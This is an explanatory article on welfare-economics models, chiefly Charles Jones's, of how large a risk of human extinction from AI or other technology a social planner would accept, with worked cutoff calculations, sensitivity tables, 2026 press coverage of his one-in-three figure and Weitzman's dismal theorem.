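# Risk aversion and the acceptable probability of human extinction from technology

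## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

Some technologies could make life much better for everyone but could also kill everyone. People have had this fear about nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and since 2023 much of the discussion has concerned artificial intelligence (AI). Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how high a probability of human extinction would be worth accepting for such benefits. Their answers differ widely. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) obtained figures from under 1 percent to over 90 percent by changing a handful of assumptions.

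In the simplest version of the choice, a society can either do without the technology and continue as before, or use it. If the society uses it, everyone becomes better off with probability 1 − δ and everyone dies with probability δ. The cutoff probability, δ*, is the largest δ at which using the technology is no worse than doing without it. This version assumes that the gamble happens once, that waiting can't make it safer, and that everyone shares equally in the gain.

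This set-up is not specific to AI. In an earlier paper, Jones posed nearly the same choice for scientific research of any kind. The research has a high probability of producing an idea that raises consumption and a small probability of ending in a disaster that kills the decision-maker.

### Expected utility and the cutoff rule

Average consumption, meaning the goods and services a person uses in a year, is a poor guide to how much risk to accept. A second $40,000 a year does less for a person than the first, and life is worth more to people than the money they spend in it. Suppose the technology either doubles everyone's consumption or kills everyone, and count the consumption of the dead as zero. At δ = 50 percent, average consumption across the two outcomes is the same as today, so anyone who cared only about the average would accept any risk below 50 percent. Few people would risk their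 lives at such odds to double their income.

Economists fix the calculation with a utility function, a rule u(c) that assigns a level of well-being to a yearly consumption of c. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Because this gamble concerns a whole society, economists also imagine a social planner, a hypothetical decision-maker who chooses whatever gives society the highest expected welfare. The planner is a device for adding up welfare and does not address who may impose such a gamble on whom.

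Write U(with) for society's welfare if the technology works, and U(without) for its welfare if nobody uses the technology. Give extinction a welfare of zero, a choice explained below. Using the technology then has an expected welfare of

(1 − δ) × U(with) + δ × 0

and the planner goes ahead as long as this exceeds U(without). At the cutoff the two are equal, so (1 − δ*) × U(with) = U(without), which rearranges to

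δ* = 1 − U(without) / U(with).

The right-hand side also equals [U(with) − U(without)] / U(with), the gain from the technology as a share of total welfare in the world where it works. If the technology accounts for a tenth of the welfare in that world, a risk of up to a tenth is worth taking.

In Jones's simplest version, N people consume a constant amount c forever, and the planner discounts future welfare at a yearly rate ρ, so total welfare is N × u(c) / ρ. Both N and ρ appear in the numerator and denominator of the cutoff rule, so they cancel. The cutoff is therefore the same for a village as for eight billion people, and it doesn't depend on how much the planner cares about the future. This result no longer holds once consumption grows or the technology changes how long people live.

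### Diminishing returns and the curvature parameter

An extra thousand dollars matters more to someone who lives on $5,000 a year than to someone who lives on $500,000. Economists call this diminishing returns to consumption, and most of the extinction calculations describe it with a single number, the curvature parameter γ (gamma). For a person whose consumption is c, the value of one more unit is c^(−γ), so when consumption doubles, the value of the next dollar falls to a half if γ = 1, a quarter if γ = 2 and an eighth if γ = 3.

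The utility functions that behave in this way are

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)  if γ is not 1,
u(c) = ū + log c  if γ = 1,

where log is the natural logarithm and ū ("u-bar") is a constant whose purpose will become clear shortly. Economists call this the CRRA family, for "constant relative risk aversion", and the name comes from gambles over income. Offer a woman an even chance of doubling her consumption or halving it. At γ = 1 she is indifferent. At any γ above 1 she refuses, and she refuses at $200,000 a year just as she does at $20,000, since only the proportions count. For this reason γ also goes by the name of the coefficient of relative risk aversion. A single number thus has to describe both how fast consumption loses its value and how much people dislike gambles, although some theories separate the two.

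When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, ū, which it approaches but never passes however rich people become. To see why, suppose consumption starts at 1 and doubles repeatedly. At γ = 1, every doubling adds about 0.69 to utility, so enough doublings will carry it past any level. At γ = 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and the next 0.125, and the gains from endless doubling add up to 1. At γ = 3, each doubling adds a quarter as much as the one before, and the gains add up to 0.5.

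Economists call utility of this kind bounded. Starting from a consumption of 1, the most utility a person can still gain is 1/(γ − 1), which is 100 when γ is 1.01, but only 1 when γ is 2 and 0.5 when γ is 3. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound.

### Death at zero and the value of a year of life

The constant ū matters here because one of the outcomes is death. In most of economics it makes no difference, because adding the same amount to every level of utility doesn't change the ranking of incomes or of gambles over incomes.

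Utility has no natural zero. Jones sets the utility of death to zero and calls this "a free normalization", because any other number would do if the utility of being alive moved by the same amount. (Whether zero is also the right value for the end of humanity, as distinct from the deaths of the people now living, is disputed.) With death at zero, a life worth living must have a utility above zero, and the formula does not give one without ū. At γ = 2, for example, the term c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) equals −1 when c = 1 and is negative at every income. A planner who left out ū would therefore count extinction as better than life at any standard of living. Adding ū raises the utility of being alive by the same amount at every income, and its size determines how much better it is to be alive than dead.

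Jones based that size on what people give up for safety. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists then put the value of a statistical life (VSL) at $10 million. This is a price for small reductions in risk, and it doesn't imply that a particular person would accept $10 million to be killed. The US federal government generally uses about this figure when it sets health, safety and environmental rules, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

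Jones spread the $10 million over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, which makes $250,000 for each year of life. Consumption per person in the United States was about $40,000 on his figures. A year of life is therefore worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it, and this multiple is what he calls v. In terms of the utility function,

v(c) = u(c) / [u′(c) × c],

where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. The numerator is the utility of being alive for a year. Dividing by u′(c) converts that utility into money, and dividing by c expresses the money as a multiple of a year's consumption. The multiple can be well above 1 because u′(c) measures only the last and least valuable dollar that a person spends, while the earlier dollars bought food and shelter.

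If we measure consumption in units of today's level, c = 1 now, so u′(1) = 1 for every γ and v = u(1). Setting v = 6 therefore means choosing ū so that u(1) = 6, which gives ū = 6 for γ = 1, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

More recent figures support much the same value. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) puts American consumption per person in 2023 at about $56,000. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates with new values, gives a VSL of $13.2 million for the same year. Over 40 years of remaining life, these figures give a v of about 5.9. The step from small risks to large ones is less well supported. A VSL describes what people pay to avoid a small chance of dying, and applying it to a 5 or 10 percent chance of death for everyone relies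 on the assumption in expected utility theory that people weigh probabilities in strict proportion.

### A worked example

Suppose that the technology, if it works, immediately and permanently doubles everyone's consumption, which would otherwise stay at 1. Take γ = 2, so that u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Utility is 7 − 1 = 6 without the technology and 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 with it. The cutoff is 1 − 6/6.5, or 7.7 percent. The same steps give 10.4 percent at γ = 1 and 5.9 percent at γ = 3.

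In the limiting case that economists call a singularity, the technology makes consumption infinite. At γ = 2 the term 1/c vanishes, utility reaches its ceiling of 7, and the cutoff is 1 − 6/7, or 14.3 percent. At γ = 3 the ceiling is 6.5 and the cutoff is 7.7 percent. At γ = 1 utility has no ceiling, so U(with) is infinite, the ratio U(without)/U(with) falls to zero, and the cutoff is 100 percent. The planner should then accept any risk of extinction short of certainty. The table also includes cutoffs for a small benefit and a tenfold one, worked out in the same way.

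| Permanent rise in consumption | δ* at γ = 1 | δ* at γ = 2 | δ* at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Twofold | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Tenfold | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| Infinite | 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

The cutoff keeps rising down the γ = 1 column, but in the γ = 3 column it has almost stopped rising by the third row. There, going from ten times today's consumption to an infinite amount raises the acceptable risk by only a tenth of a percentage point.

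The top row hardly varies with γ because all three utility functions have the same slope at today's consumption and, since Jones fits each of them to v = 6, the same height. For a small proportional gain x, the cutoff is therefore close to x/6 whatever γ is. The functions diverge only at higher consumption, where the slope falls quickly or slowly depending on γ, so γ matters more the larger the benefit. Two planners who disagreed about γ could still agree about a technology with ordinary benefits, but they would be far apart on one that might multiply incomes tenfold. Jones's most quoted result, that a planner with logarithmic utility might rightly accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, depends on a benefit of that size.

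For γ above 1, the bottom row follows a short formula:

δ* = 1 / [1 + (γ − 1) × v].

No increase in consumption, however large, can justify a risk above this limit. At γ = 1.5, for example, the limit is 25 percent.

The value of life, v, also strongly affects the cutoffs. With no diminishing returns (γ = 0) and v still at 6, a doubling of consumption would justify a risk of 14.3 percent, far below the 50 percent that came from averaging consumption alone. Most of the fall from 50 percent to the figures in the second row is therefore due to v, and the rest is due to curvature. A lower v raises the cutoffs. If Jones had used the older VSL of $10 million with the newer consumption figure of $56,000, v would have been about 4.5, and the cutoff for a doubling at γ = 2 would have been 10 percent instead of 7.7 percent.

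The example favours the technology by assuming that consumption would otherwise stay at today's level for ever. If incomes would have risen anyway, the technology adds less to them, and for γ above 1 the cutoff for a singularity is lower than the bottom row shows.

### Extinction, existential risk and the "Faust parameter"

Much of the literature discusses existential risk, a broader term than extinction. Philosophers generally use it for the risk of any event that would end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. An unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or a permanent worldwide tyranny would therefore count, even if billions of people survived. The journal version of *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) also describes existential risk as a danger of catastrophic outcomes, "even possibly human extinction", but the bad outcome in its equations is always the death of every human.

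The difference affects the arithmetic, since zero is the value of death and survivors are not dead. If the catastrophe left a world with welfare U(bad), the cutoff would become

δ* = [U(with) − U(without)] / [U(with) − U(bad)].

In the earlier example, where consumption doubles and γ = 2, the cutoff would rise from 7.7 to 10 percent if the catastrophe left a quarter of today's welfare. If people found the resulting future worse than death, U(bad) would be negative and the cutoff would fall below 7.7 percent. A cutoff calculated for extinction therefore does not apply to existential risk in general.

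The cutoff probability also has an informal name, the "Faust parameter", after the legendary scholar who sold his soul for knowledge. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined it in a February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?*, as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, where answers exist. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Like Jones's cutoff, it is the highest risk a person would accept, but the benefit is knowledge rather than consumption, and the catastrophe need not kill everyone.

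The 0.02 is a cutoff for how much risk the benefit would be worth, which a person has to compare with a separate estimate of how much risk there is. Some readers took it for an estimate of how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Aaronson pointed out the confusion in a follow-up the next month, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, where he also put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction at about 2 percent. Because that estimate matched his cutoff, the two-branch choice would leave him close to indifferent. He nevertheless favoured continuing the research, with extreme caution. He thought the same race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the century well above 2 percent even without counting AI. The two-branch choice leaves out both considerations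 because it treats the world without the technology as perfectly safe.

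## Calculations in which the benefit is higher consumption

The worked example assumed that consumption rose all at once and would otherwise have stayed constant. Jones dropped these assumptions one at a time in *The AI Dilemma*, which contains two models. In the first, a society chooses how long to use AI, and each additional year brings more growth and another chance of extinction. In the second, it takes the risk once, at the start, and the extra growth arrives gradually over the following decades. Jones also found that the acceptable risk is much higher if AI lengthens lives, but the figures below count only the benefit from consumption.

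### Choosing how long to use the technology

Suppose that using AI makes consumption grow at g = 10 percent a year and carries an annual extinction risk of h = 1 percent. (Jones uses δ for both this yearly risk and the one-time risk; here h denotes the yearly risk to distinguish the two.) After T years of use, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−hT). For simplicity, Jones lets all the growth and risk occur immediately, so T in effect measures how intensively the society uses AI. If people survive, they stop using AI, keep their new standard of living forever and face no further danger. If they never use it, consumption stays at c₀.

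The planner chooses the T that makes expected welfare as large as possible:

e^(−hT) × N × u(c₀e^(gT)) / ρ.

Population N and the discount rate ρ again only scale the total, so they have no effect on the best T. What matters is whether one more year of use is worth having. With probability h, that year kills everyone, and each person loses u(c) for every year that would have followed. If it doesn't, consumption rises by the proportion g, which adds g × u′(c) × c to each person's yearly utility. The planner therefore carries on as long as

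h × u(c) ≤ g × u′(c) × c.

Dividing both sides by h and by u′(c) × c leaves v(c), the value of a year of life, on the left. The planner stops when

v(c) = g / h.

With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, the ratio on the right is 10, so another year of AI is worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times what they consume in it. Americans today put this multiple, v, at about six, so the planner starts using AI. As people grow richer, v rises because further consumption adds less and less to a life that is already good, and the planner stops when v reaches 10.

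How long v takes to reach 10 depends on how fast it rises with consumption, which depends strongly on γ. At γ = 1, v = 6 + log c, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10 percent growth a year, that takes 40 years. With a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, the chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. At γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 11/7, or 1.57, times today's.

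| γ | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Consumption at which use stops (today = 1) | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

A 55-fold rise is roughly equal to all the growth of the past 2,000 years, according to a summary of Jones's May 2023 lecture at Markus' Academy, an online seminar series at Princeton (Markus' Academy, 2025). American output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

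The planners in the top two rows would judge the same plan very differently. For the planner with logarithmic utility, 40 years of AI brings a 67 percent chance of surviving with a utility of 10. The expected value is 6.7, which is higher than the 6 that people have now. For the planner with γ = 2, the same 40 years would raise consumption 55-fold but utility only from 6 to 6.98. After multiplying by the chance of survival, the expected value would be 4.7, more than a fifth below the current level.

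The 33 percent is the total risk at the point where the planner with logarithmic utility would prefer to stop, rather than a cutoff probability in the sense of δ*. The highest risk this planner would accept is greater. If the planner could only accept or reject the 55-fold rise as a whole, the cutoff would be 1 − 6/10, or 40 percent. If the choice were between no AI and using AI for a fixed period, the planner would choose AI for any period up to about 95 years, by which time the total risk is 61 percent.

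### Changing the annual risk

If the annual risk is 2 percent, the ratio g/h falls to 5. This is below 6, the value people already place on a year of life, so the planner never starts using the technology. The result holds at every γ, because Jones fits all the utility functions to v = 6 at today's consumption. The planner uses the technology only if the annual risk is below 10/6, or 1.67 percent. At γ = 1, doubling the risk from 1 to 2 percent therefore changes the recommended use from 40 years to none. Jones described both values for the annual risk as "completely made up" and thought that the range of real uncertainty surely included both.

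Smaller changes matter too. At γ = 1 the total risk that the planner ends up taking is

1 − e^(−(1 − 6h/g)),

and this has an odd consequence. At h = 1.5 percent the planner uses AI for less than seven years, at a total risk of 9.5 percent. At h = 0.5 percent, when each year is three times safer, the planner goes on for 140 years, consumption rises more than a millionfold, and the total risk is 50 percent. As h shrinks towards zero, the total climbs towards 63 percent. A safer technology thus leads this planner to accept a *higher* chance of extinction overall, because a year of extra growth never stops being attractive enough and the safer years are so many more. Nothing like this happens at γ = 2, where the total never passes about 5.4 percent, whatever the annual risk.

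The answers are just as sensitive to the other inputs. If AI brought growth of 5 percent instead of 10, at an annual risk of 1 percent, the ratio would again be 5 and the planner would not use AI. The planner would also not use it if people already valued a year of life at ten times their consumption. With v at 4.5, the figure from combining an older VSL with newer consumption data, the planner with logarithmic utility would use AI for 55 years and accept a 42 percent risk of extinction.

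Jones's assumption of 10 percent annual growth is deliberately generous to AI. The United States has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and on one standard account of growth, in which new ideas come from researchers, reaching 10 percent would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast. Jones also pointed out that great benefits and great danger may well occur together, since an AI able to transform living standards is the kind most likely to threaten humanity. If he is right, it makes little sense to combine a very high g with a very low h, the combination that produces the largest accepted risks.

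### Rich and poor

Because v rises with consumption, people on different incomes would want to stop using AI at different points, though extinction would kill all of them regardless of whose preference prevailed. With γ = 2 and an annual risk of 1 percent, anyone who consumes less than 1.57 times the American average would want to use AI until they reached that level, and anyone above it would want no use. At an annual risk of 2 percent, the average American would want no use, but someone who consumes half as much would still favour more than five years of it, at a total risk of about 10 percent.

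In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research first published in May 2024, Jones inferred that poorer countries might be more willing than rich ones to run the risk. He also told the institute that the entrepreneurs who design AI systems may tolerate more risk than the average person, and so may take gambles that most people would decline.

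The direction of the claim about poorer countries is reasonable, but the utility functions are fitted to the average American. They describe moderately poorer people tolerably well and fail for very poor people. At γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which reaches zero when consumption is a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Below that level, the function implies that being alive is worse than being dead, and the very many people who live on less plainly do not think so. Jones noted a related problem, crediting the economist Sherwin Rosen: v should probably never fall below one, since a person would give up all of a year's consumption to be alive to consume.

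### A one-time risk followed by years of growth

The calculation so far requires a number for the annual extinction risk from AI, which nobody knows. The other model doesn't require one. It assumes that when the society adopts AI, everyone dies immediately with probability δ. If they survive, consumption grows at 10 percent a year from then on, instead of the 2 percent it would have grown without AI. The model gives the highest δ at which adopting AI is worthwhile, called δ*, and readers can compare it with their own estimate of the risk.

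The benefits now arrive over time, so the planner has to weigh later years against earlier ones. The planner discounts future utility at a rate ρ, but the population grows at the birth rate b minus the mortality rate m, and more people means more welfare in later years. The effective discount rate is therefore ρ − b + m. Jones took ρ − b to be 1 percent and mortality to be 1 percent a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years. The effective rate is then 2 percent, so one unit of utility every year forever is worth 1/0.02, or 50 units today.

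When γ = 2, utility each year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Discounted at 2 percent a year, the constant 7 adds up to 7 × 50 = 350 units. From this we subtract the discounted total of 1/c. Because 1/c shrinks at the growth rate g and is also discounted, its total is 1/(0.02 + g).

- Without AI, g is 2 percent, the total to subtract is 1/0.04 = 25, and welfare is 325.
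- With AI, g is 10 percent, the total to subtract is 1/0.12 = 8.3, and welfare is 341.7.

The highest probability of extinction worth accepting for a permanent fivefold increase in the growth rate is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

The higher consumption from AI is worth so little to the planner with γ = 2 because ordinary growth brings welfare close to its maximum. Utility can't exceed 7, so welfare can't exceed 350, and the world without AI already reaches 325. At 2 percent growth, incomes double in 35 years and double again in the next 35, so AI brings forward affluence that people or their grandchildren would have had anyway.

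The same steps give a cutoff of 1.9 percent at γ = 3 and 35 percent at γ = 1.01, the value that Jones used to stand for logarithmic utility. At exactly γ = 1, utility after t years is 6 + gt, and its discounted total is 6/0.02 + g/0.02². This total is 350 units without AI and 550 with it, so the cutoff is 36 percent.

Jones took the 35 percent to confirm the earlier result of 33 percent. Both results imply that logarithmic utility permits very large risks, but the numbers are close partly by coincidence. The 33 percent is a preferred amount of risk, while the 35 percent is a maximum. Only the maximum depends on the discount rate. With an effective rate of 4 percent instead of 2, the cutoff at γ = 1 would drop from 36 to 24 percent.

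The cutoff also depends on how fast the economy would grow without AI. If consumption would otherwise stagnate, the cutoff at γ = 1 would be 45 percent instead of 36. The proportional effect is much larger at γ = 2, as the table shows. The table's last column gives the cutoff for a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite as soon as the society adopts AI.

| Growth without AI | δ* for 10 percent growth (γ = 2) | δ* for a singularity (γ = 2) |
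|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 12.2% | 14.3% |
| 1 percent | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| 2 percent | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 percent | 3.4% | 5.7% |

A society has more to gain from the gamble if its prospects without AI are poor. Someone who expects ordinary growth to slow should therefore tolerate somewhat more risk than Jones's figures imply, and someone who expects growth to speed up without AI should tolerate less.

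### Infinite consumption

At γ = 2, a singularity immediately raises everyone's utility to its maximum. Welfare is then 350 units, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1 percent.

| γ | δ* for 10 percent growth | δ* for a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

In the lower rows, going from very fast growth to infinite consumption raises the cutoff by only a percentage point or two. Jones told SIEPR that growth of 10 percent a year would be "just as good as a singularity", since everyone would end up as rich as Bill Gates. This is roughly right for a planner with γ = 2, who gets two-thirds of what a singularity could add from 10 percent growth, but badly wrong for a planner close to logarithmic utility, whose cutoff rises from 35 to 93 percent between the two cases.

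We can find a general formula for γ above 1 by repeating the hand calculation with letters. Write r for the effective discount rate and g₀ for growth without AI. Welfare per person in a singularity is the ceiling, discounted:

U(singularity) = ū / r.

Without AI, welfare falls short of this by the discounted total of the term that depends on consumption:

U(without) = ū / r − [1 / (γ − 1)] × 1 / [r + (γ − 1)g₀].

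The cutoff is the shortfall divided by U(singularity), which is

δ* = r / {(γ − 1) × ū × [r + (γ − 1)g₀]}.

Nobody observes ū directly, but at today's consumption v = ū − 1/(γ − 1), so (γ − 1) × ū = 1 + (γ − 1)v. Putting this in gives

δ* = 1 / [1 + (γ − 1)v] × r / [r + (γ − 1)g₀].

The left-hand factor is the cutoff when consumption would otherwise have stayed constant, which is 14.3 percent at γ = 2. The right-hand factor lowers it to allow for ordinary growth, which would have provided part of the benefit anyway. At γ = 2 this factor is 0.02/0.04, so the cutoff halves to 7.1 percent. At γ = 3 it is a third, so the cutoff falls from 7.7 percent to 2.6 percent. A higher γ therefore reduces the cutoff in two ways, by lowering the value of infinite riches and by making ordinary growth a better substitute for them. A higher discount rate raises the cutoff because it gives less weight to the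 later years, when ordinary growth would have made people rich.

The value of a year of life, v, enters only through the left-hand factor. At γ = 2, v = 3 gives 1/4 × 1/2, or 12.5 percent, and v = 12 gives 1/13 × 1/2, or 3.8 percent. Halving or doubling Jones's figure of 6 thus changes the acceptable probability by nearly a factor of two, which is small compared with the difference between the results for γ = 2 and γ = 1.

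In the worked example, a planner with γ = 1 accepted any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, and Jones pointed out that the same holds for every γ below 1. In the simple case of an immediate and permanent rise in consumption, a planner facing a 99 percent risk multiplies the utility of success by 0.01 and compares the result with today's utility of 6, so success must have a utility of at least 600. At γ = 0.5, where utility is 4 + 2√c, consumption of about 89,000 times today's is enough. At γ = 1, where utility is 6 + log c, the planner needs log c = 594, or consumption of about 10²⁵⁸ times today's. Even this implausibly large amount is finite, so a singularity, which by definition brings infinite consumption, exceeds it. The same reasoning applies to any risk below 100 percent.

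Jones called this result "unappealing" and thought it fitted with economists' habit of concentrating on γ above 1. Disliking a conclusion is arguably weak evidence against the assumption behind it, but there is another reason to distrust the near-100 percent figures: they depend on amounts of consumption far outside anything that people have experienced or could describe. Even at γ = 1.01, where utility has a ceiling of 106, a millionfold rise in consumption takes utility only from 6 to 19. Getting halfway from today's utility to the ceiling would take 2¹⁰⁰ times today's consumption, a number with 31 digits. An immediate and permanent millionfold rise would justify a risk of about 63 percent, and the other 30 points of the 93 percent cutoff come from consumption beyond even that level. At γ = 2, by contrast, a tenfold rise already provides nine-tenths of the possible gain in utility. Deciding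 which γ is realistic requires evidence on how people choose, and that evidence concerns ordinary incomes.

### What Jones claims for the exercise and what he leaves out

Jones wrote that whether society should shut AI down depends on parameters nobody can measure precisely, and that the models are meant to show which forces matter. According to SIEPR, he later warned that the results are not predictions or recommendations.

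He also listed several omissions. Spending on AI safety might lower the risk, and it might be best to wait until the risk has fallen as far as it can and then apply calculations of this kind. The planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person has a 10 percent chance of dying either way. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and Jones acknowledged that a planner who agreed with them could set lower cutoffs. He left open how anyone would bring about a shutdown.

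That last omission matters because the 40-year plan depends on people being able to stop. At the end of it, they switch the AI off, keep a standard of living 55 times today's and never face the risk again. Suppose instead that a society can't stop once it starts, so 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk both continue for as long as humanity lasts. The effective discount rate rises from 2 to 3 percent, because humanity is less likely to survive to each future year. At γ = 1, welfare with AI is 6/0.03 + 0.10/0.03², or 311 units, against 350 without it. Even the planner with logarithmic utility, who would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a limited period of AI, would then refuse to start.

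### The one-in-three figure in 2026

The 33 percent result attracted little notice outside economics until late June 2026, when Jones joined the AI company Anthropic. On 25 June Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, posted a sentence from the 2023 paper on social media. The sentence, as Miotti (2026) quoted it, states that "with log utility" it is "optimal" to accept a one-in-three risk of extinction for a two-in-three chance of living standards 55 times as high.

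Some of the coverage that followed dropped the opening condition about log utility. *Riesgo de extinción a cambio de vivir mucho mejor*, from the Argentine news site Info San Pedro, led with the sentence but omitted that condition, though it explained that the paper was a theoretical exercise and not a prediction, and gave the assumed risk of 1 percent a year. PlayGround.ru, a Russian gaming site, used the headline *Экономист Anthropic назвал "оптимальным" риск исчезновения человечества ради сверхразумного ИИ* ("Anthropic economist called the risk of humanity's disappearance 'optimal' for the sake of superintelligent AI"). Коваленко's (2026) article in the Ukrainian magazine *Focus*, *«Приемлемая» 33-процентная вероятность вымирания людей*, kept the condition in the quotation but then reported that Jones considers a 33 percent risk of extinction acceptable.

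The paper does not support that last statement. It uses "optimal" for what a planner would choose if γ = 1, v = 6, growth is 10 percent, the annual risk is exactly 1 percent and the planner can stop. The same table gives 4 percent for γ = 2 and 2 percent for γ = 3, and zero for all three values of γ if the annual risk is 2 percent. Jones did not say that γ = 1 was correct, and he objected to what it implies about a singularity.

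An economist who is a friend of Jones made much the same defence in the newsletter Platypus Economics, adding that Jones wrote the paper before he moved to Anthropic. Whether to take the bet, on this account, depends on whether ever more material abundance keeps making life better or whether the benefits run out at some point, as they do with slices of pizza. (The newsletter puts the gain in consumption at 45-fold and not 55-fold because it compounds the 10 percent once a year, while Jones compounds it continuously.)

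The critics still have a point, because economists routinely use the logarithmic utility that Jones assumes. SIEPR's article calls it a common way to represent consumers' preferences. Anyone who relies on it for ordinary policy questions but finds a one-in-three chance of extinction intolerable has to say which of the other assumptions is wrong. One candidate is the assumption that human extinction is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths of everyone alive.

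## Calculations that depend on how bad extinction is assumed to be

The curvature parameter γ doesn't measure how much better it is to be alive than dead, so a γ of 2 or 3 doesn't determine the highest acceptable risk of extinction without an assumption about how bad extinction is. Jones gave death a utility of zero and fitted the utility of being alive to v = 6. Under those assumptions, if consumption would otherwise stay constant, a planner with γ = 3 accepts up to a 7.7 percent risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. If extinction instead counts as the loss of 99 percent of consumption, the same planner accepts up to 0.01 percent. If it counts as the loss of all consumption, the planner accepts no risk.

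### Extinction as a collapse in consumption

Climate economists have often modeled catastrophe as a very large fall in consumption and left out deaths, so they haven't needed to put a value on life. Every outcome is a level of consumption, so ū adds the same amount to the utility of each and drops out of the cutoff.

Suppose that consumption stays at 1 without the technology, becomes infinite if the technology works and falls to a fraction f of today's level if it fails. For γ above 1, the part of utility that depends on consumption is −c^(1−γ)/(γ − 1). It equals zero if the technology works, −1/(γ − 1) without the technology, and −f^(1−γ)/(γ − 1) if the technology fails. The cutoff is the gain from success divided by the distance between the best and worst outcomes, which gives

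δ* = f^(γ−1).

With f at 1 percent, the cutoff is 1 percent at γ = 2 and 0.01 percent at γ = 3.

| How the calculation treats extinction | δ* at γ = 1.5 | δ* at γ = 2 | δ* at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption falls to 10% of today's | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| Consumption falls to 1% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Consumption falls to 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Consumption falls to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
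| Death has zero utility and v = 6 | 25% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

Extinction leaves nobody to consume anything, so anyone who takes this approach literally should set f to zero. With γ above 1, no benefit can then justify any risk, because utility has a ceiling but falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. With γ below 1, utility has a floor but no ceiling, and a planner with γ = 0.5 would accept a 29 percent chance of zero consumption in exchange for a doubling of today's consumption. At γ = 1, utility has neither a ceiling nor a floor, but it falls slowly. For a doubling of consumption, the cutoff is 13 percent if failure leaves a hundredth of today's consumption and still 4.8 percent if it leaves a millionth.

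A planner cannot avoid every risk of extinction, because the world without the technology carries some risk too, at least from asteroids. If zero consumption has a utility of minus infinity, adopting the technology and forgoing it both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the planner cannot rank them, even if one is a million times more likely to end in extinction.

### The dismal theorem

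The Harvard economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, reached an infinite result without assuming any definite probability of zero consumption. His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. He asked how much consumption people today should give up to add one certain unit to the future. If today's consumption is 1, the answer is

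β × E[C^(−γ)],

where C is future consumption, β is a discount factor for later utility, and E denotes the average over all possible values of C, weighted by their probabilities. The term C^(−γ) is the value of one more unit to people who consume C, so it is very large if the future turns out very poor.

If the logarithm of C is normally distributed with a known spread, the average of C^(−γ) is finite. Very low values of C make C^(−γ) enormous, but the probability of those values shrinks faster than C^(−γ) grows.

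In practice, people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and there are few for unprecedented events. Weitzman therefore averaged over all possible spreads, giving less weight to larger ones. Each normal distribution has thin tails, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls off very quickly. Their average, a Student's t distribution, has fat tails because some weight always remains on very wide distributions. The probability of a fall of size y in log consumption then shrinks only as a power of y, while the value of one more unit of consumption grows exponentially, as e^(γy).

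An exponential eventually outgrows any power. Suppose γ = 2, the probability shrinks as y^(−10), and consumption has already fallen tenfold ten times. An eleventh tenfold fall makes the next unit of consumption a hundred times more valuable, but it is only about 60 percent less probable than the tenth. The contributions to the average therefore keep growing, and their sum is infinite. More data makes the power larger and delays the point at which the exponential overtakes it, but no finite amount of data prevents this. The result holds for any γ above zero.

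An infinite answer is no guide to policy, so Weitzman added a floor. He assumed that people die if consumption falls below a level D, gave death a utility of zero and chose D to match what people pay for safety. If λ (lambda) is the value of a statistical life as a multiple of consumption per person, the floor is

D = [1 + (γ − 1)λ]^(−1/(γ−1)).

At γ = 2, a λ of 100 puts the floor at about 1 percent of today's consumption, and a λ of 1,000 puts it at about 0.1 percent. A λ of 100 is a rough estimate for one human life. Weitzman thought λ was presumably much higher for the loss of civilisation or of life on Earth. Under the dismal theorem, for any given amount of data, the sacrifice people should make today grows without limit as λ rises. The floor keeps that sacrifice finite, but its size then depends on λ, which nobody knows.

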